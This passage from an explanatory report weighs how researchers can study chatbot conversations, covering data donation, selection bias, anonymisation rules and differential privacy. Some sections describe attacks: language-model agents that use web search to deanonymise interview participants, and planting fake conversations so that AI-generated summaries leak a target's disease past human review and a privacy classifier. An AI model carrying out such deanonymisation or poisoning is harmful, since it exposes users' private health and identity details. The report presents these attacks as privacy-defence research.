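A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

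These evaluators are mainly meant to judge the dangers of building more powerful models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* expects them to verify safety practices, report incidents, and track figures such as how much of the company's research is now done by AI. A psychologist who wants to know what Claude says to lonely teenagers may not qualify. Employee-like access may not include the logs either, since Tamkin and colleagues say only a small number of Anthropic's employees can read users' conversations, and only for limited purposes.

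Still, an evaluator allowed to read some conversations could do the missing check of Claude's labels. METR already has a team inside the company, but it was a partner in the pilot, so another organisation should probably check that study.

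## Access through users who donate their conversations

Researchers can ask users to donate full transcripts of their conversations. The Center for Humane Technology says this kind of data donation "can ignore the companies entirely". Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in the EU to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then give to researchers.

Donation also handles consent better than the other routes. Under Article 40, a regulator can order a company to hand over conversations without asking the people who wrote them, and Anthropic did not ask users to approve the individual studies in its pilot. Donors choose whether to join a specific study, though other people named in their chats have no say. However, researchers see only the conversations of people who agree, and they often can't tell how those people differ from everyone else.

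### From a chat account to a research server

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a website that guided people through donating their conversations. Each participant requested their data from OpenAI, which sent a set of files. The team did not collect the file containing the participant's name, phone number and email address. To take part, participants had to donate the file containing their conversations, which included the time of each message and the model that answered. They could also choose to donate uploaded documents and images, their ratings of replies, and a list of chats they had shared. The team paid them $2 for a survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 more for the optional files.

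Ideally, donors can filter their chats before anything leaves their computer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, wrote a browser extension that exported people's Character.AI conversations and let them delete sensitive passages before uploading the rest. This gives donors control, but they may delete passages they are ashamed of that psychologists most need. A tool could leave a marker wherever a donor had cut something, so that researchers would know how much was missing.

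A consent process can let donors set the terms of their donation. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss experiment on people's willingness to donate chatbot data, gave some participants a dashboard for choosing which data to share, for what purpose, where to store it and for how long.

Leaving out the profile file does not remove names that appear in the conversations, so someone still has to remove those after the upload. An intermediary can do this before the researchers see anything, as a support group did for some of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues.

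Researchers must then store and analyse the data without exposing it further. Karnam and colleagues keep it on secure servers, share it with no third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. They used GPT-4o to label the conversations because OpenAI already had them, so no additional company would see them. Zhang and colleagues, whose donors had written to Character.AI, ran an open model on their own server to summarise each session, then used GPT-4o to find themes in the summaries.

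### The main collections

Karnam and colleagues' dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations from 300 people, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and accepted only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so researchers can learn little from the dataset about people who try ChatGPT a few times and stop. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older.

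The team describes the donations as an exercise of GDPR rights, but 149 of the participants lived in the United States, where that law generally doesn't protect them. Americans depend on state privacy laws or on OpenAI's willingness to offer them the same download.

Companion chatbots are harder to study this way. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused 553 transcripts donated for an earlier study, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. The researchers kept only 145 after removing very short transcripts and role-play that had no connection to the user's real identity. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of how chatbots respond to sincere distress, but they could leave out people like the participant in the Stanford study who began by writing fiction and came to believe that a character was sentient.

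The 98 remaining Character.AI transcripts do not include the settings that define each character, so Chu and colleagues could not tell whether a cold reply came from the company's model or from a user who had asked for a cold character. The donors had also chosen which transcripts to share. To see how a chatbot's behaviour changes over time, the team used an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The model asked users in distress fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed.

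The largest of these paid collections comes from Measure Protocol, a company that pays volunteers for their data. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 6,304 of the company's users in the United States and India, covering August to October 2025. It found that about half had discussed money with a chatbot, but that users rarely asked one to carry out a transaction.

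Bilal and colleagues compared their sample with census figures. In the American group, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of adults nationally, and 52% lived in households earning under $50,000, compared with 30%. In the Indian group, 89% were aged 18 to 34 and more than three-quarters were men. Chatbot users are younger than the general population, so some of the age gap is expected, but the census can't show how much.

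*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses an extended American sample of 2,626 people to study when users fail to follow a chatbot's answers. The researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers and let only authorised team members see them. A panel like this saves researchers from recruiting thousands of people themselves, but they depend on another company's account of how it found the participants.

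Researchers built the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by offering free access to chatbots and recording the conversations. Anyone can download them and check a published result, which isn't true of InVivoGPT. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both, along with a third public collection, to study whether people learn while using chatbots for coding and writing.

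The models in these collections are now old. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from April to August 2023, more than three years ago. WildChat's first million conversations, from 2023 and 2024, were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later version runs into 2025, but it also predates the models people use now. A researcher could use either collection to develop a method, but not to find out whether today's ChatGPT gives safe advice.

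WildChat is also a poor record of people's lives. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and just 837 would have qualified for InVivoGPT. WildChat's users may also have held back because they knew their chats would be shared, whereas InVivoGPT's participants had written most of their messages before anyone asked them to donate.

### What a long history adds

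A donated history can cover years of a person's chatbot use. Participants in InVivoGPT had used ChatGPT over an average of 714 days, whereas OpenAI's study with MIT covered three months. Karnam and colleagues could therefore see habits change. The share of active participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

Full histories also include failures that users didn't notice. If the woman who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen donated all her chats to a study of medical advice, a pharmacist could find the mistake in the answer even though she had liked it.

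Researchers can link a donated history to information the chatbot company doesn't have. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers histories from 766 people who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others, and sought emotional support about twice as often. Yet in conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended a professional to both groups at almost the same rate, 16.9% and 16.0%.

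OpenAI could count late-night chats, but without the questionnaire it would not know which users were depressed. It also couldn't reliably infer this from the chats, since Sehgal and colleagues' best model for predicting symptoms from language alone did only slightly better than chance. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse.

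Donors can also supply records from companies other than the chatbot's provider. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched people's ChatGPT histories with their work on Prolific to see who had used the chatbot to answer research studies. In a separate survey, 11% of people said they had ever used AI this way, but the histories showed that 68% of 408 donors had. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Many of the people surveyed had probably forgotten or preferred not to say.

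The same data is reassuring about the questionnaires that donation studies rely on, because ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the donors' submissions.

Scientists with donated transcripts don't need a company to approve their paper, and they can check their software's labels against the text, which Anthropic's partners couldn't do. Karnam and colleagues had people read 50 conversations and found that GPT-4o's labels were right 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the question. GPT-4o was right 72% of the time about whether someone was treating ChatGPT as a companion, an adviser or an assistant, which makes the reported rise in companionship less certain.

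### How selection bias distorts the results

Selection bias arises when the people in a sample differ from those outside it. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users have had a distressing conversation with it. To estimate this share, researchers invite 10,000 users to donate their conversations. Of the 9,000 who haven't had a distressing conversation, 30% agree. The 1,000 who have are more reluctant, and only 15% agree. The sample then contains 2,700 people without distressing conversations and 150 with them, so the measured share is 5.3%, little more than half the true figure.

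The error could also go the other way, if people who have had a bad experience are keener to take part.

| Donation rate among people with distressing chats | Donors with distressing chats | Other donors | Measured share (true share 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, half the rate of others | 150 | 2,700 | 5.3% |
| 30%, the same rate | 300 | 2,700 | 10.0% |
| 60%, twice the rate | 600 | 2,700 | 18.2% |

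In general, if *p* is the true share of people with distressing chats and *r* is their donation rate divided by everyone else's, the measured share is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). The formula does not depend on the number of people invited, so a bigger study would have the same error. With 2,850 donors, the usual margin of error would put the share between about 4.4% and 6.1%, a range that excludes the true share. Inviting more people would narrow that range and make the wrong result look more trustworthy.

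It is hard to guess which row of the table applies to a real study. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 237 donated their chats. People with lower well-being and those who told the chatbot more about themselves were more likely to donate, though shame may keep some people from doing so.

Comparisons over time are more reliable. If the true share rose from 10% to 15% and reluctant users kept donating at half the rate of others, the measured share would rise from 5.3% to 8.1%. Both measured figures are too low, but researchers would correctly conclude that the problem had grown by about half. For this reason, Karnam and colleagues present their results as trends, not as estimates for all users.

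Weighting can correct for differences that researchers can measure. If women are half as common among donors as among users, researchers can count each woman's data twice. Distress is harder to weight for, because researchers don't know how common it is among people who didn't donate. They can find out by giving everyone a questionnaire before asking for donations, as Zhang and colleagues did. In the example, researchers would learn from the answers that distressed people had donated at half the usual rate. Counting each of them twice would bring the measured share back to 10%.

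This works only if distressed people who donate have had similar conversations to distressed people who don't. Someone whose chatbot helped them plan a suicide attempt may be less willing to share than someone whose chatbot only upset them, even if both give the same answers to the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results for it. They predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but left out well-being and self-disclosure, although their own analysis had linked both to donating.

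People on Prolific or in Measure Protocol's panel have already decided to sell their time or data, and may worry less about privacy than most. Researchers could reduce this bias by inviting people at random from a population register, or by asking a chatbot company to invite random users. Many would still refuse. Sehgal and colleagues report that of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, only 425 also shared their Prolific records. The company could also publish a few summary statistics for everyone it had invited, such as the share with a self-harm flag. Comparing these with the same statistics for donors would show how unusual the donors were, without exposing any more conversations.

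### People who cannot donate

Weighting can't correct for a group that is entirely missing from the sample. All the donors to InVivoGPT and to Zhang and colleagues' study were adults. Researchers usually need a parent's permission to study a child, but teenagers who tell a chatbot things they can't tell their parents are unlikely to ask for that permission. An ethics board can sometimes waive the requirement, though it might hesitate when a study collects teenagers' most private messages.

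People in the middle of a crisis may be unable to give valid consent, and it would be wrong to press them for it. Researchers can approach them after they recover, but this leaves out people who don't recover. Some will also have deleted their conversations by then, and a download can't include conversations the company no longer has.

People who have died can't donate their conversations, so the most serious cases are the least likely to reach researchers. Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations because they had his devices. The GDPR does not cover the dead, and relatives who can't open the account depend on national law or a court order. Chatbot companies could let users decide in advance whether to donate their chats to researchers after death, much as people register as organ donors.

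### Making donation work at scale

Donation studies are still too small to examine rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, 100,000 donors would include about 70 such people. Paying each donor $7, as Karnam and colleagues did for a survey and conversations, would cost $700,000 before any recruitment fees. If people agreed to donate as often as the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey did, researchers would have to invite roughly 477,000 people to get that many donors.

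A donation button in the chatbot's settings would make it much easier for users to donate their conversations. They could choose a study, exclude any conversations they wanted to keep private, and have the company send the rest to a research archive. Article 20 of the GDPR already lets people have some data sent directly from one organisation to another where this is technically feasible. But it covers only data that the person provided, so a company could argue that it must send the user's questions but not the chatbot's answers.

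A button would also give the company back some control, since it could decide which studies to list. An independent body could keep the list instead, and users should still be able to download their chats and donate them without the button.

Those downloads need to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own extension for Character.AI, and a tool like that can stop working whenever the company redesigns its website. Companies could publish the format of their export files and give notice before changing it. The files could also include more of what shaped each reply, such as a character's settings and the user's stored memories. The files that Karnam and colleagues list contain no safety scores, though a score attached to someone's account is arguably personal data that the person has a right to see.

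Donation tools need legal protection because a chatbot company could otherwise close the accounts of researchers who collect chats through a browser extension, as Facebook did to the researchers behind the Ad Observatory. The law should also protect donors' accounts, because people who keep years of work in ChatGPT are unlikely to risk losing it for a $5 payment.

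## Whether conversations can be studied without exposing people

Supporters and opponents of access disagree about whether researchers can study chatbot conversations without exposing the people in them. The Center for Humane Technology thinks medicine has already solved this problem. It points to UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers study the health of half a million volunteers. Opponents can answer that a medical record has fixed fields, such as age and diagnosis, whereas people may tell a chatbot anything.

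### When data counts as anonymous

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft test for anonymous data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- **No isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
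- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about an individual.

Data that fails one of these may still be anonymous, but only if further analysis shows that nobody could realistically use the weakness to identify anyone. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

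The island Latin teacher's message about his drinking would fail all three. His details are unique because nobody else teaches Latin at the island's only secondary school. The school's website probably names him, so a reader could link the message to him and learn that he drinks before lessons.

The inference criterion allows guesses about a person that don't rely on that person's data. In the EDPB's example, someone could infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement doesn't draw on any data about Connor. One way to check is to produce the results with and without a person's record. If the guess is equally accurate both times, the results haven't exposed that person. A finding that many teachers ask chatbots about alcohol would therefore be acceptable, even if it made a reader wonder whether a particular teacher does.

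Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone. According to the law firm Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation ICO's latest compliance guidance*, the intruder is assumed to be reasonably competent, to have resources such as the internet, and to investigate, for example by questioning people who know the individual. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* says organisations can ignore purely hypothetical risks, but should take stronger precautions before publishing data than before sharing it with known recipients.

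Both regulators therefore ask whether identifying someone is likely, not merely conceivable. But the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a dataset with one chat like the teacher's isn't anonymous, even if the other 99,999 are unremarkable. It also warns that AI agents will probably make identifying people quicker and cheaper.

### Removing names

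Software that deletes names, addresses and phone numbers is cheap and stops readers from identifying someone at a glance, but it would leave the Latin teacher's message unchanged. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) argues that true anonymisation is unachievable for social media data, because people's behaviour and connections can identify them after the obvious identifiers are removed. Chats are less exposed in that there is usually no public copy to match them with, but they often contain more personal detail.

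Asking a language model to leave out private information is not reliable either. *CLIOPATRA*, the study of privacy in Anthropic's summary tool, tested this on 100 invented medical chats. Claude Haiku 3 was told to describe each chat briefly and omit identifying information. Its descriptions still revealed the person's age in 22% of cases and their disease in 49%. However, the instructions mentioned names, locations and phone numbers but not ages or diseases. An age and a disease may identify someone together even if neither would alone.

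The best evidence on how easily models can identify people comes from interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about their work. The interviewer had told the largest group of participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (January 2026) used a language model with web search to compare descriptions that scientists in the interviews gave of their projects with published papers. The model could often find the matching paper, which narrowed down who the scientist was and sometimes identified them.

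Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified people in the interviews, as well as pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News. They report that their identifications were usually correct and that the same work would take a human investigator hours. In October, *AgentDoxx* (2026) reported a search of all 1,250 transcripts with one of OpenAI's smaller models. In the first pass, the model named a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 people, or 9.9%. Some of these matches were probably wrong, because the researchers had not yet checked for false ones.

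These rates may not apply to ordinary chats. The interviews were about people's jobs, and scientists publish their work under their own names. A single question about a rash gives an investigator much less to search for. But a two-year chat history could contain the rash, the user's job and the name of their street. Removing identifiers is still worth doing because it protects people from accidental recognition, but it doesn't make transcripts safe to publish.

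### Hiding small groups

A minimum group size stops a reader from looking up the one user who asked about a rare disease. It also hides rare problems, including some of the most dangerous. In the earlier example of a pharmacist studying painkiller advice, the 12 users on blood thinners would have been too few to report.

Readers can sometimes work out a number omitted from a published table by subtracting the others from the total. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. The table lists 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", and omits "high" because the group is too small. The one remaining conversation must have been "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation in itself, which seems fair, since the reader still doesn't know who was frustrated.

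Two tables together can reveal more than either one alone. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. According to an internal report, there are six engineers, and the five who make up one team are paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The same could happen with chats. Suppose one table shows that 61 teachers in Scotland asked a chatbot about their drinking, and another, which leaves out the islands, shows 60. Both counts are above a minimum of 50, but subtracting one from the other reveals one island teacher. To prevent this, a company would have to check each new table against all the earlier ones.

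Anthropic avoids most of the problem by drawing a new random sample for each study. It says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. The Center for Humane Technology would prefer access that lets researchers follow users over time, which would need stronger protection than the 2026 pilot had.

### Attacks on summaries

Minimum group sizes also depend on the other people in the group being real. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack that plants fake conversations. The researchers built their own copy of Anthropic's tool and mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

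When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for up to 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an AI that guessed without seeing the summaries. An attacker who answered only when confident gave an answer for 17% of targets and was always right. The leaks were worst with the Qwen models, where an attacker who answered only when confident gave an answer for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time. The tool's final safeguard, a model that checks summaries for private information, flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

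Larger samples were safer. With 100,000 conversations, the attack on Claude models worked for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But for those 2%, its results were always correct.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult. An outsider would have to plant conversations before knowing what the study was about or which dates it covered, and the results would have to get past human reviewers. *CLIOPATRA* responds that outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information in advance. It also presents a version of the attack whose results look innocent to a reviewer.

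Random sampling is probably the stronger defence. If a study gives each conversation a 1 in 400 chance of being included, the target's conversation will usually be left out, so an attack on a particular person would nearly always fail. Someone who had hundreds of similar conversations during the study would be less safe. An attacker could still get 49 fake conversations into the sample by planting about 20,000, from enough accounts to meet the minimum number of users. That is achievable, since Anthropic has attributed millions of exchanges to companies copying its models.

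### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. They also had Anthropic's written description of the attacks it wanted to prevent. Anthropic considered it a privacy failure if the team could name a user or learn something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation.

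The team didn't identify anyone, but they recognised a popular open-source project because many unrelated people had used it and a description had kept some of its distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation, since the project's users remained unknown. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, make the descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases itself using the team's method.

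This is good evidence that an outsider with a modest budget could not easily identify people from that release, but weaker evidence about other releases and attackers. The team worked only from finished results, which Anthropic's staff had already checked by hand. They did not test attacks involving planted conversations or a dishonest researcher, because Anthropic had judged both risks to be small. Anthropic also defined success and reported the outcome.

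A harder audit would include volunteers who agreed to let the company put their conversations in the sample. The auditors would receive a few facts about each volunteer, of the kind a nosy colleague might know, and the company could then count how many of the volunteers' secrets the auditors discovered. The 2026 audit had no list of known targets, so it couldn't measure how many the auditors missed.

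### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Facebook used to protect its data on shared links, offers a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker will try. The noise makes each result almost as likely as it would be if any one person's data were missing. It is the EDPB's with-and-without comparison with a number attached. In the form that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use, a method *M* is differentially private if

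Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

for every set of possible results *E* and every pair of datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record. The record can be a conversation or everything from one user. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With an *ε* of 0.5 and a *δ* of zero, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with someone's data as without it. The *δ* is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails.

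Suppose a company finds 375 conversations in which its chatbot gave bad painkiller advice to users on blood thinners. In 12 of them, it also told the user not to bother asking a pharmacist. The company wants to protect each user completely, and counts at most 20 conversations per user. One person could therefore change either count by up to 20.

A standard method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is usually near zero and equally likely to be negative or positive. The distribution's scale is the largest change one person can cause divided by *ε*, which here is 20 / 0.5 = 40. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 57.

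The noise is tolerable for the count of 375. The published figure has about an 85% chance of being within 75 of the true count, which is close enough to show that the problem is common. The count of 12 becomes useless because the noise is typically several times larger than the count, and its published figure has a 37% chance of being below zero.

A larger sample would help, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. If the company analysed 100 times as many conversations and found 1,200 cases instead of 12, a standard deviation of 57 would hardly matter. The company could also count fewer conversations per user, but this would hide more of what happens to heavy users, who may be most at risk.

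Protecting individual conversations instead of users would also reduce the noise. Its scale would fall to 2 and its standard deviation to about 3, so even the count of 12 would be informative. But someone with 20 conversations in the data would have a much weaker guarantee. Their combined *ε* could reach 10, which allows a result to be up to about 22,000 times as likely with their data as without it. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore say whether its guarantee applies to each conversation or to each person.

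If the company adds noise separately to the counts of 61 and 60 Scottish teachers, subtracting one from the other no longer reveals whether there was an island teacher. However, each new result about the same people weakens their privacy, and the values of *ε* add up. Ten results with an *ε* of 0.5 each give a total of 5, so at some point the company has to stop answering questions about that data.

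### Differential privacy for chatbot summaries

Counts are fairly easy to protect this way, but written descriptions are harder. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce them. It groups similar conversations using a method with built-in noise, drops groups that appear too small, and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a prepared list. It then adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes each description receives only the most common keywords, so it has no private text to repeat.

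In the researchers' tests on a public chat collection, privacy protection greatly reduced the range of topics Urania covered. With the loosest privacy setting, where the grouping step alone had an *ε* of 10, Urania covered about 72% of the topics in a comparable system without such protection. With an *ε* of 2 for that step, it covered under 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge rated Urania's descriptions better in most comparisons, perhaps because they were more focused, but gave both systems very low scores for how well they summarised the conversations.

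Urania resisted the planted-conversation attack better. *CLIOPATRA* reports that with Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time at an *ε* of 25 and 65% at an *ε* of 50, compared with 100% for the copy of Anthropic's tool. Both settings are much looser than privacy experts would normally accept. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers, so he has some interest in Urania doing well, though its advantage is what one would expect from the mathematics.

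Several newer systems try to lose less information. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose topics from a noisy list of common keywords. Under strict privacy, its topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random. CALLIOPE can protect either a conversation or a person. *SHIP* (2026) shows that such a system can still miss many topics. With an *ε* of 10, it found all three topics in one test conversation but only one of five in another.

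The method in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects people by limiting how much each user can add to the totals. The analyst must first fix a list of concepts without looking at the private data. The method therefore suits tracking known failures month by month, but it can't reveal a failure that isn't on the list. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and reviews rather than chatbot conversations.

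The most encouraging result comes from real use of Urania. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had made or edited images. They report a total *ε* of at most 0.04 for each conversation, so including one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Even a user with 20 conversations would have an *ε* of at most 0.8. The study still produced about 800 groups, some as specific as pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. The large sample probably helped a lot.

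No person read the prompts or looked at the images, so nobody could check whether the model had labelled the conversations correctly. The team therefore treat their figures as a guide to what is more or less common, not as precise measurements. They also could not tell whether two conversations came from the same user. Neither limitation matters much for a study of image editing, but both would be serious for a study of people who become more deluded from week to week.

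### Secure environments

Researchers who need the text itself can read it in a secure research environment. Because they have no copies of their own, a stolen laptop or a careless email can't expose thousands of people. If the environment has no internet connection, it also blocks the web searches that made it easy to identify people in the interviews.

The staff who check what leaves the system need to look for more than names, because a small count, a striking quotation or two tables that differ by one person could each identify someone. A wife might recognise her husband from a single sentence quoted in a published paper, so researchers would often have to paraphrase. These checks take time, and a doctoral student may wait days for permission to export a chart.

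A secure environment does not make the transcripts anonymous. The EDPB encourages restrictions on access but says they are not enough by themselves. In its example, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses, with each person's sex, year of birth and rough postcode. The institute has strong security but still considers what would happen if hackers, the authorities or the recipient of a misdirected email got the table, and concludes that none of them would know which patients were in it. That conclusion would not hold for the Latin teacher, because his message contains everything a stranger needs to find him. Researchers should therefore treat transcripts as personal data.

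The comparison with medical archives is also weaker here than supporters suggest. UK Biobank's participants chose to join, and the European Genome-phenome Archive, another of the Center for Humane Technology's examples, gives access only under strict consent terms. Most people in a company's chat logs never chose to take part in research, so these archives are a better model for donated conversations than for a random sample of all users' conversations.

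### Sending questions to the data

The Center also gives the example of Sentinel, a system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers keep their own patient records. Researchers send in questions and receive only the answers.

Anthropic's pilot worked in a similar way, but with only one company. The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared system so that a researcher could ask all of them the same question, such as how often each company's chatbot recommends a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. The system would also avoid creating a new archive for hackers and police to target.

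The companies would have to agree on what counts as mentioning suicide, or the answers would not be comparable. As in Anthropic's pilot, researchers would not be able to read a surprising case to find out what had happened. The answers could also expose people even if the data stayed in place. Someone who could send unlimited questions could ask about Scotland, then about Scotland without its islands, and subtract to get the figures for the islands. A system like this would need minimum group sizes, a record of past questions and, for sensitive subjects, added noise.

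### Choosing a safeguard

The right protection depends on what the researcher receives.

| What researchers receive | Suitable protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Secure environment, with names removed and a small sample | A researcher recognises someone |
| Labels for each conversation | Secure environment | A rare combination of labels points to one person |
| Counts and summaries for approved researchers | New random samples, large minimum groups and human review | Planted conversations or subtraction reveal a secret |
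| Counts and summaries for the public, especially from repeated studies | Differential privacy for each user | Noise hides rare failures |

A file of conversation labels can expose people even if it contains no text. Twenty yes-or-no labels allow more than a million combinations, so many of the rows in a file of 250,000 conversations could be unique, and the file could fail the EDPB's first criterion. It should stay in the secure environment, and researchers should take out only totals.

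Some studies will need more than one kind of protection. The Hamburg psychiatrist who wants to know how often OpenAI's software misses suicidal users might expect about ten missed cases in 20,000 conversations. She and her colleagues would have to read some of the transcripts, so a secure environment is the only realistic option. Adding the noise from the painkiller example to protect each user would make her count of ten useless. The staff checking her results could instead let her publish that the software missed roughly one conversation in 2,000, with no ages, places or quotations, which would give a motivated intruder very little information for identifying anyone.

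## Whether summary counts can reveal chatbot failures

Whether summary counts are enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company that releases only counts can reasonably ask why outsiders need more. Its critics answer that counts cover only what somebody thought to count, and that outsiders cannot check them without reading some of the conversations.

| Research question | Example | Least revealing data that could answer it |
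|---|---|---|
| How common is a known failure? | How often does the chatbot approve ibuprofen for someone on warfarin? | Counts, with a hand-checked sample if the failure is rare |
| Does it change between versions? | Does the latest model make this mistake less often? | Counts for each version, with a new hand check each time |
| How does it develop over weeks? | Does the chatbot agree with a delusion more readily after a month? | Labels that link one person's conversations |
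| What failures has nobody named yet? | What else goes wrong when people ask about medicines? | Transcripts, with summaries to suggest where to look |

### Counting a rare failure

Suppose a chatbot responds dangerously in 0.15% of conversations. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used in its pilot, would contain 375 of these failures. Suppose a model then reads the whole sample, catches 90% of the failures, and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Because failures are so rare, it would return 2,496 false alarms along with 338 real failures, and only 12% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations instead, there would be about 250 false alarms, and 57% of its flags would be right.

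The published count shows only the total number of flags. The last row of this table adds a chatbot that fails much more often.

| Real failures | Other conversations wrongly flagged | Failures caught | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1% | 338 | 2,496 | 2,834 | 12% |
| 375 | 0.1% | 338 | 250 | 588 | 57% |
| 2,874 | 0.1% | 2,587 | 247 | 2,834 | 91% |

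A company that reports 2,834 dangerous conversations might have a mediocre detector and a chatbot that fails once in 667 conversations, or a good detector and a chatbot that fails once in 87.

Social media companies have the same problem when they measure how often people see banned posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are of banned content, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags false. They add that most false alarms at Pinterest are borderline posts, not innocent ones, so even an inflated figure gives some information about what users see.

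Chatbot studies already report rates this low. *Who's in Charge?*, which used Anthropic's tool on 1.5 million Claude conversations, found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140. If the rating model had wrongly given that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. But a moderate case rated as severe would also be within one level, so this doesn't show how many of the severe ratings were right. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

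### What a hand-checked sample adds

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations would quickly distinguish the two chatbots that each produced 2,834 flags. If clinicians read 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations from each chatbot, they would confirm about 24 failures for the chatbot with 375 failures and about 183 for the one with 2,874. From the 24, they could estimate that roughly 210 to 460 of that chatbot's flagged conversations were real failures.

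A company could instead measure its detector's error rates on a separate set of hand-labelled conversations and use them to correct the count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because a raw count from an imperfect model is generally biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

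true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

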